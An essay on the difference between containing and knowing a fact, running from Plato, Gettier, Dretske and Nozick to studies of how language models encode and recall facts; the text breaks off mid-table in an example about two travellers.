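# Knowing versus containing knowledge, and when an answer can be relied on without checking

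## What the difference between knowing and containing is

Knowing a fact, in the ordinary sense, takes more than holding a record of it. A medical library holds the correct doses of thousands of drugs, but nobody thinks the library knows them. What else knowing requires is one of the oldest questions in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The question now comes up daily outside philosophy too, because people ask computer programs questions and have to decide whether to rely on the answers. Here, a container is anything that holds a record of a fact, such as a book, a database, a brain or a program, whether or not it also knows the fact.

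A library, a parrot, a student and a language model can each contain knowledge. The library has a shelf of geography books. The parrot has picked up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and repeats it. The student has memorised Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number and can write it out in full in an examination. The language model, a program trained to predict text, returns "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

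All four hold or produce truths, but in the library somebody else has to find the page. The parrot says its sentence at breakfast whatever anyone has asked, and it would say "Lyon is the capital of France" if its owner had repeated that instead. The student will probably answer correctly if he is asked in different words whether the primes run out. He takes the theorem to be true, so a headline about the discovery of the last prime would surprise him, and he may be able to point to the line of the proof where he stopped following. The language model can also answer a question in unfamiliar wording, and it can often use the answer, for example to work out which railway station a traveller needs. It is much harder to say whether the model takes anything to be true.

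If the student has learned only the order of the symbols in the proof, he does not know *why* there is no largest prime, and as far as the proof goes he is close to the parrot. He may still know *that* there is none, because a teacher he has good reason to trust told him so. Whether he knows therefore depends on what he is supposed to know. Analyses of knowledge usually concern propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised January 2026) distinguishes this from knowing a person or a city.

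Everyday speech sometimes sets a very low bar for knowing. The philosopher John Hawthorne points out that if a teacher wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural way to find out is to count the pupils who answer "Vienna", without asking how they got the answer. By that standard, a language model knows an enormous amount. Most philosophers who accept this lightweight sense of "know" think there is also a more demanding one, and the disputes are about that second sense.

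### Plato's aviary

The difference between owning a piece of knowledge and having it ready goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue in which Socrates and a young mathematician, Theaetetus, look for a definition of knowledge. In the English translation published by Perseus, Tufts University's online classical library, Socrates first says that a man who has bought a cloak but is not wearing it possesses it without, in one sense, having it. He then imagines an aviary in the soul, empty in childhood, where each thing a person learns is a bird that he catches and shuts inside. The person possesses the bird from then on, but to have it in hand he must catch it again.

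So there are two hunts, one to stock the aviary and one to catch a bird already in it. The second hunt explains why an expert in arithmetic, who in a sense knows all the numbers, still has to count. He is retrieving knowledge he already has. It also explains how someone can mistake eleven for twelve while knowing both numbers. He reaches for one bird among many in flight and catches another, a ringdove instead of a pigeon.

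Socrates is pleased with this explanation at first. Then he notices that every bird in the aviary is a piece of knowledge, so the man who errs has caught a piece of knowledge, and holding it would have to be what makes him ignorant. Theaetetus suggests adding birds of ignorance, so that the man who errs has caught one of those. Socrates answers that the man will think he has caught knowledge. His mistaking ignorance for knowledge then has to be explained, which is the original puzzle again. A further aviary, stocked with knowledge about which birds are which, would raise the same problem.

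Commentators blame the failure of Plato's aviary on its birds, which stand for pieces of knowledge and are too simple, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*. A person who wrongly adds five and seven is looking for "the number that is the sum of 5 and 7", and can look for it under that description without realising that it is twelve. The aviary has birds for eleven and twelve but cannot represent descriptions, so the hunter must already know which bird he wants. On this reading, thinking lies mostly in what a person does with pieces of knowledge and much less in the pieces themselves.

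The aviary's owner caught the birds himself, by learning, and Socrates is willing to say that he knows whatever is inside, so the aviary is not like a library. The image still helps with the library and the parrot, because it shows how little a stock of truths does by itself. A hand that reaches into the stock produces right answers some of the time. Something has to direct the hand, and Socrates objects that a second stock can't do that.

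### Justified true belief, and Gettier's counterexample

After the aviary, Socrates raises a different objection to the idea that knowledge is just true opinion. In his example, lawyers persuade a jury about a robbery that only an eyewitness could know about. Even if the verdict is correct, he says, the jurors have a true opinion but not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the dialogue points out that he gives two reasons that do not fit together: the water-clock leaves the lawyers too little time to teach the jurors anything, and the jurors have the story only at second hand. If hearsay alone rules out knowledge, hardly anyone knows their own date of birth, but if the problem is haste and rhetoric, good testimony can pass knowledge on.

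Theaetetus then recalls hearing that knowledge is true opinion together with an account, or reason. In the modern version, a person knows that P exactly when P is true, the person believes P, and the person is justified in believing P. Truth is required because nobody can know something false, such as that 84 is prime. Belief means having settled the question, which is stronger than leaning one way. The justification condition excludes a man who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails and turns out to be right. A justified belief has good support, but the believer need not have stated that support. Most people know that five plus five is ten but wouldn't know how to defend it.

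Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its supposed wide acceptance as a convenient fiction, since most statements of it came from its critics. The most important attack came from the philosopher Edmund Gettier in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), a paper of about three pages. His argument needs only two assumptions. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if someone is justified in believing P, sees that Q follows from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then they are justified in believing Q.

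Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, because the company's president assured him so, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, because Smith counted them ten minutes ago. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing it. But he clearly does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and his evidence was all about Jones.

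Cases like this are much older than Gettier. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. Bertrand Russell described a man who read the correct time off a stopped clock. Adding a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on any false step, deals with Smith, who reasoned from a falsehood about Jones, but it doesn't deal with every case. Suppose a man sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. He formed his belief just by looking, so it is hard to find a false step in his reasoning, yet he is still right by luck. Nearly all epistemologists accept that the three conditions are not enough, but no replacement has won general agreement.

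### Seeing the reasons, or having a good link to the truth

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the third condition. Internalists hold that knowing requires something internal to the knower, typically reasons the knower could find by reflection. Externalists deny this, and many of them hold that the right kind of connection between the belief and the fact is enough, even if the believer is unaware of it. For instance, a dependable process may have produced the belief, or the belief may track the truth. A closely related dispute concerns justification alone, and a person can consistently be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification.

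Internalists have two famous cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects readers to agree that Norman is not justified in believing this. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* reproduces in full Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, who has an accurate thermometer in his head that a surgeon implanted without telling him. It gives him correct thoughts about the temperature, and he correctly thinks it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says that he surely does not know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

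Externalists answer with cases in which someone seems to know something without being able to give reasons for it. In Amia Srinivasan's example, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot name anything he did. He is racist, and she has picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Many readers want to say that she knows. Some philosophers say the same of people who sort newborn chicks by sex, quickly and correctly, but cannot say how. Nour and the chick-sorters are no better able than Norman to give reasons, so I doubt that more cases of this kind will settle the matter. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* describes Ernest Sosa's proposal for reconciling the two sides, which is that externalists are explaining "animal knowledge", which comes about without reflection, and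 internalists are explaining "reflective knowledge". The notes add that people are often tempted to attribute animal knowledge to computers as well.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The weights come to store facts because a model that stores something about Paris predicts sentences about France better. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook, divides the training that follows into fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches form; preference tuning against a learned judge of quality; and reinforcement learning, in which a program such as an exact-match check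 scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a question *x* and an output *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the terms *p*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), so each token depends on everything before it. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the question.

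*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a small-scale run of this sequence in chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic written reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles whose solutions a program could check. Models with longer pretraining learned faster from reinforcement and ended up better, and the researchers found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-weight model. In Plato's terms, a better-stocked aviary made the second hunt easier to teach, but the comparison is loose because what a model stores in its weights is not divided into separate items like birds.

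The written reasoning looks like what an internalist asks for, because it sets out reasons anyone can read, but the training gives less assurance than this suggests. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning strengthens any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A chain with a false step gets full reward if its final answer is right, as Smith's deduction about the ten coins would have. An externalist will care less about the quality of the written steps than about how often, and under what conditions, the process gets things right.

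### Two questions

Someone who receives an answer might wonder whether its source knows, or whether it is all right to act on the answer without checking. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

A thermometer outside a kitchen window reads four degrees, and it has agreed with other thermometers for years. A person choosing a coat can rely on it without checking, but the thermometer does not know that it is four degrees. It takes nothing to be true and makes no use of the reading. It still would not know if it had a loudspeaker that announced "four degrees" when someone pressed a button. David Armstrong, an early externalist, used thermometer readings as a model for knowledge in people, whose beliefs can be related to facts as a good reading is related to the temperature. A friend who says "four degrees" is different from the thermometer, as we can tell mostly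 from what else the friend does, such as putting on gloves, warning about ice, or remarking that the thermometer hangs too close to the boiler vent.

Someone can also know the answer when others should not rely on his word. The eyewitness in Plato's robbery example knows who did it, but the jurors should not convict on his word if he has a motive to lie or if they cannot tell him from a liar. Whether he knows depends on him and the robbery, while whether they may rely on him also depends on their evidence about him and the consequences of a mistake. Those consequences matter for instruments too. A thermometer that is sometimes two degrees out is accurate enough for choosing a coat, but not for deciding whether a child has a fever.

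Whether a system knows something and whether its answers can be relied on without checking are related questions. Edward Craig traced the concept of knowledge to the need to pick out good informants, people whom one can ask and believe. But the second question can be answered without settling the first. A hospital could measure how often a language model gives the correct dose, for a stated list of drugs and a stated way of asking, and use the results to decide which answers a pharmacist must check, even if its staff still disagreed about whether the model knows any pharmacology.

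## Storing a fact and getting it out again

A railway timetable informs passengers only if its figures depend on when the trains leave. If the printer had picked the figures at random and happened on the right ones, a passenger might still catch his train, but only by luck. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, made this kind of dependence the basis of a theory of information. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

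P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, but P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. In words, the signal makes the fact certain, and it was not certain before.

A signal can be a ringing telephone, a track in the snow or a line of print. In Dretske's example, a thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room but not of somebody else's, even if both are at 72°F, because it would have given the same reading if the other room had been colder. On this account, false information doesn't exist, so a wrong time in a timetable isn't information. Dretske also holds that the information on a page is there whether or not anyone knows how to extract it.

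### Counting bits

Dretske's definition concerns which fact a signal carries, while Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how much information it carries, in bits. The result of throwing a fair die is one of six equally likely possibilities, so it carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries log₂ 2, or exactly 1 bit. The amount of information a source carries about an answer is the reader's uncertainty before consulting the source minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

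Suppose a list has both "yes" and "no" printed beside each of 1,000 even-odds questions. The list contains every true answer. But a reader who consults it is still at even odds on every question, so it carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about which answers are true. Now take a source that gives a single answer to each question and is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is the true one. The uncertainty that remains on each question is

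−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so this source carries about 0.53 bits per question, or roughly 530 bits over the thousand. It gives 900 right answers but only a little over half the information, because nothing marks out the hundred wrong ones. A source that is right 10% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits, since a reader who knows its record can reverse every answer.

Like the useless list, a language model includes both "Paris" and "Lyon", because it gives some probability, however small, to every possible string of tokens. It carries information about the capital of France only to the extent that its probabilities depend on which city is the capital.

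By Dretske's stricter standard, the 90% source never carries the information *that* an answer is "yes", because it never makes the answer certain. He gives three reasons for requiring certainty. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry two facts separately by making each 0.91 probable, without carrying the two together. Second, copying would lose information. If an original is accurate and a copy is faithful, each with probability 0.91, the copy may fall below the threshold even though each link is above it. Third, someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no better threshold than 1.

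The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske makes the requirement easier to meet by holding some things fixed. A voltmeter's spring could suddenly weaken, but he treats its soundness as a "channel condition" and leaves its failure out of the calculation. He concedes that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. The choice is hard for a language model, because the model's answer can change with the direction of the question or the random selection of a token. Shannon's graded measure is easier to apply to language models.

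### Knowledge without a knower

If information can sit on a page that nobody reads, perhaps knowledge can too. Karl Popper argued for this in his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. He distinguished physical objects and states of mind from a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments, which people create but which then exist independently of them. One example is a book of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints. Popper counts every figure in it as objective knowledge, though no mathematician ever had the figures in mind and nobody may ever look most of them up.

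Popper also compares two disasters. In the first, all machines and tools disappear, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but the libraries and people's ability to learn from books survive. He thinks civilisation could eventually recover. In the second, the libraries disappear too, and he expects recovery to take thousands of years. The two cases differ only in whether the books survive, so the books must contain something important that is in nobody's head.

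One objection is that a store nobody can query is only a record. The survivors of Popper's first disaster can still read, and the libraries would be useless to them if they couldn't. Popper anticipated this objection and required that somebody could, in principle, come to understand the book. That condition is weak, because the list with both "yes" and "no" beside every question meets it. Each line is intelligible even though the list is worthless.

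I think Popper's argument shows that records can serve a purpose that no living memory serves. It does not show that the library knows anything, and Popper did not claim that. He used "objective knowledge" as a name for what the books contain.

### Otto's notebook

A record can also be much closer to a person than a library is. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in it, and walks there too. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

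Clark and Chalmers argue against saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. We don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, and they see no more reason to explain Otto's actions by his beliefs about his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that support counting his notebook entries as beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. He can get at its contents easily. He automatically accepts what he finds there. And each entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure about the last feature, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

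They usually answer an objection by finding the same weakness in Inga. To the objection that a thief could take Otto's notebook, they reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. If the problem is that Otto cannot read in the dark, they point out that Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. Another objection is that Otto has to look at the address. They respond with the film character the Terminator, whose memories appear as text in his field of vision, and doubt that this makes the memories any less his.

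The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that some thinking takes place outside the brain from the claim that particular beliefs can be there, and finds the second more contentious. Other critics, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that something can work closely with a mind without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers can reply that their case rests on the role Otto's entry plays, not on closeness alone. But the entry doesn't play quite the same role as Inga's belief. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably drop her plan to have lunch around the corner from it, while Otto's note about lunch stays the same until he thinks of changing it.

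The third condition, automatic acceptance, amounts to relying on the notebook without checking it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake as the museum's address, and who walks there without hesitating. Even if the notebook is part of his mind, the address in it is still wrong. They think the internet fails their conditions for most people, except possibly someone unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. A person who takes every question to a language model and believes every answer would nearly meet the first three conditions, but he would fail the fourth, because he had never accepted most of the answers before he asked.

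Clark and Chalmers also describe Lucy, whose memory has a slow connection to the rest of her mind. They say she believes whatever she can easily retrieve. They would be more reluctant to say she believes something if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

When a language model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it (a lost key). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two causes apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used an automated system to write ten questions about each, and put the questions to 13 models.

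One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored this. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question. Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded casually. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those.

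Each model answered every question eight times. If a grading program marked *c* of the answers correct and *i* incorrect, the grade for question *q* is *g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*), which leaves out answers that were only partly right or that the grader could not judge. For a fact *f*, let *E* be the set of two storage questions and *Q* the set of four questions without the passage. Then

- the model **encodes** *f* if there is some *q* in *E* with *g*(*q*) > 0.5;
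- the model **knows** *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*.

A fact counts as encoded after one success, but as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The researchers tested knowing both with and without written reasoning, but always tested encoding without it, so that a model could not work out the missing name from other facts. The shares below are percentages of all facts for seven of the models.

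| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with written reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4b | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

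The paper gives the share of facts that its leading models encode but cannot recall directly as 25–33% in the introduction and 26–34% in the results. The detailed figures support the second range, since the share is 14.9 + 10.9 = 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 21.5 + 12.2 = 33.7% for GPT-5.

The Gemma3 models differ mainly in size, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts the model fails to encode falls from 85% to 23%, but the share it encodes and cannot recall, even with reasoning, rises from 13% to 32%.

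Written reasoning helps models recall facts, even though these questions have nothing to work out. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts it did not encode. The eight answers were also more consistently correct, whereas they would have agreed less if reasoning had only made them more varied. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model writes down related facts, which help it reach the one it needs. They found less of this in the Gemma3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because the prompt told them to. With reasoning, those models more often found a right answer at least once, but they gave it less consistently.

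The encoding figures of 95–98% are probably higher than they would be for facts from sources other than Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. The researchers excluded completions that looked guessable, but a model may still sometimes have worked out the name from clues in the passage of about a hundred words instead of recalling it.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models more often fail to recall a fact they have encoded when the fact is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Lack of capacity, which earlier researchers mostly blamed for errors about obscure facts,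 now looks like a smaller part of the explanation for the largest models.

Whether a question used Wikipedia-like or casual phrasing made no detectable difference. None of the 104 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The direction of the question did matter. GPT-5 succeeded on 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and on 74% when the question reversed it.

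In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others. Daphne Barrington's name came first, and the largest model, a version of GPT-3, could not say who directed the film. Its accuracy on reversed questions was about 0%, compared with 50% in the original direction when it had to supply the description and 97% when it had to supply the name. It gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

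Something similar happened with real people. GPT-4 had supplied the names of 1,573 parents of celebrities, but when given a parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name.

The models could infer "B is A" without trouble when "A is B" was in the prompt, so they did not lack the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model stores about A to help predict B, but does not reward predicting A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and certain other phrases in their normal order. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained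 the ordinary way.

The test that found GPT-5's nine-point gap is too different from Berglund and colleagues' test to show that the reversal curse has nearly disappeared. Berglund and colleagues controlled which direction their models had seen, whereas a fact from Wikipedia may well appear the other way round elsewhere in the training text.

Calderon and colleagues also found that, in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. They infer that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. I don't think this quite follows. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can go forwards from the band to its bassist and check whether the name matches, so it could pass the test with only a one-way link. The result still supports their main claim, that the models store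 the fact but have trouble recalling it.

### Answers that never come out

A more direct way to look for facts that a model stores but fails to retrieve is to examine its internal states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and scored every candidate in several ways. Some methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state.

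The study measures a model's knowledge of a question by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them put three pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order, and the probe put all eight. Averaged over models and questions, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method using outputs alone, though the advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

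For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also excluded other wordings of the correct answer.

Gekhman and colleagues say that in these cases the model knows the answer perfectly. I would say only that the model encodes it. The probe is an outside instrument that the researchers built using labelled answers, and it can find the right answer when the model cannot. The probe also chose from a limited set of candidates, which is easier than producing the answer without any options. But the result is hard to explain if the model did not contain the answer, and it is a good example of information that is stored before anyone knows how to extract it.

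People have this problem too. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it, and can often report its meaning and even its first letter. Psychologists have studied the state experimentally since the 1960s, typically by giving people a definition and asking for the word. A leading explanation is that the connection between the word's meaning and its sound has weakened. Hearing the first sound often brings the word back.

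*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cue on 16 language models by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. The analysis included only answers of two or more tokens, so the model always had something left to produce. On English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

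However, the first token can reveal a lot about the answer. Someone asked to name the host city of the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". If the correct token was not among the model's thousand most likely, its probability was below 1 in 1,000, so supplying it provides about 10 bits or more of information by Shannon's measure. Ten bits is as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions with even odds. Supplying the first token corrected under a third of these errors, compared with about two-thirds of those in which the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice.

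Sok and colleagues therefore also gave four of the models a wrong start, such as "L" for London instead of "P" for Paris. The wrong start came from a question with the same type of answer, and the model had given it a similar probability to the correct one. If the cue were only a hint, the two starts should have had similar effects. Both made the models abandon their original answers at similar rates, but the models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect is modest but clear evidence of stored knowledge, though hints probably explain some of the corrections. Having one model try 36 possible first characters helped little, because it was usually still more confident in its own wrong start.

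The human comparison is loose, as the researchers themselves say. A token can be most of a word, while the human cue is a single sound. People also tend to notice when a word is on the tip of their tongue, whereas a model may simply give the wrong answer. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) came closer to the psychologists' procedure by giving three small models descriptions of 200 objects without their names. The models' internal states carried some information about the missing names, but the signal was weak under some of the later checks. It remained unclear whether the states differed when a model failed to name the object.

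### Is "every question" too strict?

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue usually say they know it, and listeners don't normally correct them. They would not know it under Calderon and colleagues' definition, because failing one question out of four is enough to rule out knowledge. The teacher counting the pupils who answer "Vienna" has a much lower standard, since she asks one question in one direction.

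The results depend heavily on the standard used. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts. That figure and the success rates in each direction imply that it passed both questions in *at least one* direction for about 92%. The share of encoded facts with a lost key is therefore about 35% on the strict test and about 8% on the lenient one. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success and knowing requires four.

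People would probably lose marks on the strict test too. They find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found the same in many experiments on recalling sequences. Someone may know that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso when he hears the city's name, but be unable to name the capital when he hears the country's. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as a model that does no better than chance in reverse. But Calderon and colleagues did not test people on their questions, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5's 65%. A fair comparison would also have to let the models reason first, because people can think for a few seconds before answering.

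There is still a good reason to ask more than one question, because the parrot can pass a one-question test if its owner picks the right question. Requiring correct answers to different wordings rules the parrot out, and the models in this study seem to meet that requirement easily. Requiring recall in both directions is harder to defend as a condition on knowing. A nurse who can give a drug's dose when she hears its name knows the dose, even if she couldn't name the drug from the dose. She would still be the wrong person to ask to identify an unlabelled tablet.

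## Being right other than by luck

A station clock stopped at noon yesterday. At noon today a passenger glances at it and gets the right time. She remembers it, tells it to anyone who asks, and has a good reason to believe it, since station clocks usually work. But she does not know that it is noon, because a stopped clock shows the right time for only about two minutes a day, and she happened to look during one of them.

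Her storage and recall work, so she must lack a suitable link between her answer and the time. One account of that link concerns how often the process behind an answer is right. Two others concern what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

### A process that usually gets things right

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified when it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He arrived at this view, called process reliabilism, by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly don't. The degree of justification also varies with reliability. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing he saw one than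 someone who catches a distant glimpse, and distant glimpses mislead people more often.

David Armstrong's earlier theory was stricter than Goldman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Armstrong counted a belief not reached by inference as knowledge only if the laws of nature guaranteed its truth. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability and doesn't require it to be perfect, so on his account a justified belief can be false.

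Goldman's theory has two clauses because memory needs separate treatment. Memory can only give back what went in, so Goldman calls it conditionally reliable, meaning that if the beliefs that go in are true, enough of those that come out are true as well.

- If a process takes no beliefs as input, as with perception, the resulting belief is justified when the process is reliable.
- If a process works on earlier beliefs, as memory and reasoning do, the resulting belief is justified when the process is conditionally reliable and the earlier beliefs were justified too.

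On this view, whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. A man who learned a date from a good source and has since forgotten the source is still justified in believing the date, even though he could not defend it.

On Goldman's account, the passenger under the stopped clock is justified, at least if the process is reading station clocks. Goldman can accept that, because he allows for justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge in the way Gettier described. But it means that a process with a good general record can still be right by luck on a particular occasion.

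### If the facts had been different

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from a book of 1981, tries to exclude luck directly. On this account, a person S knows that *p* when

1. *p* is true;
2. S believes that *p*;
3. if *p* were not true, S would not believe that *p*;
4. if *p* were true, S would believe that *p*.

A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks" the truth. Applying them means considering only the situations most like the actual one, which philosophers call the closest possible worlds. The passenger's belief fails condition 3, because if she had looked at ten past twelve, she would still have believed it was noon.

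Nozick uses an example from Gilbert Harman to explain what condition 4 adds when *p* is already true and S already believes it. A dictator is killed, and the first editions of the newspapers report it. Later every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies the story, and everyone who encounters the denials stops believing it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would not have believed the dictator was dead if there had been no killing to report, so he meets condition 3. But he could easily have heard a denial and changed his mind, so he fails condition 4.

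The conditions also need to hold the method fixed. *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) explains this with Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her, and she would believe them. Yet she knows he is well, because she is looking at him. The test should therefore be what she would believe *by looking* if he were ill.

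The more recent safety condition starts from the belief instead of the fact. Roughly, S knows that *p* only if S could not easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions. In Ernest Sosa's version, if S believed *p*, *p* would be true. Timothy Williamson rules out error in every sufficiently similar case. Duncan Pritchard rules out error in the closest cases but allows a few errors in cases slightly further off. The passenger fails all three versions, because she could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later.

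Sosa's version is not equivalent to Nozick's condition 3, though it looks like the same condition turned round, because turning round a conditional about what would have happened can make a true one false. Suppose Boris skipped a party just to avoid Olga, who would have gone regardless. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have stayed at home too.

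### Two travellers

Anna and Ben are waiting for the same train, and both say it leaves at 14:05. Anna memorised the printed timetable last month. Ben has just read the live departure board. Suppose the railway changes the train's time at short notice on five days out of 100, and the board fails to show the change on one of those five.

| | Anna's answer is right | Ben's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
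| All 100 days | 95 | 99 |
| The 95 ordinary days | 95 | 95 |
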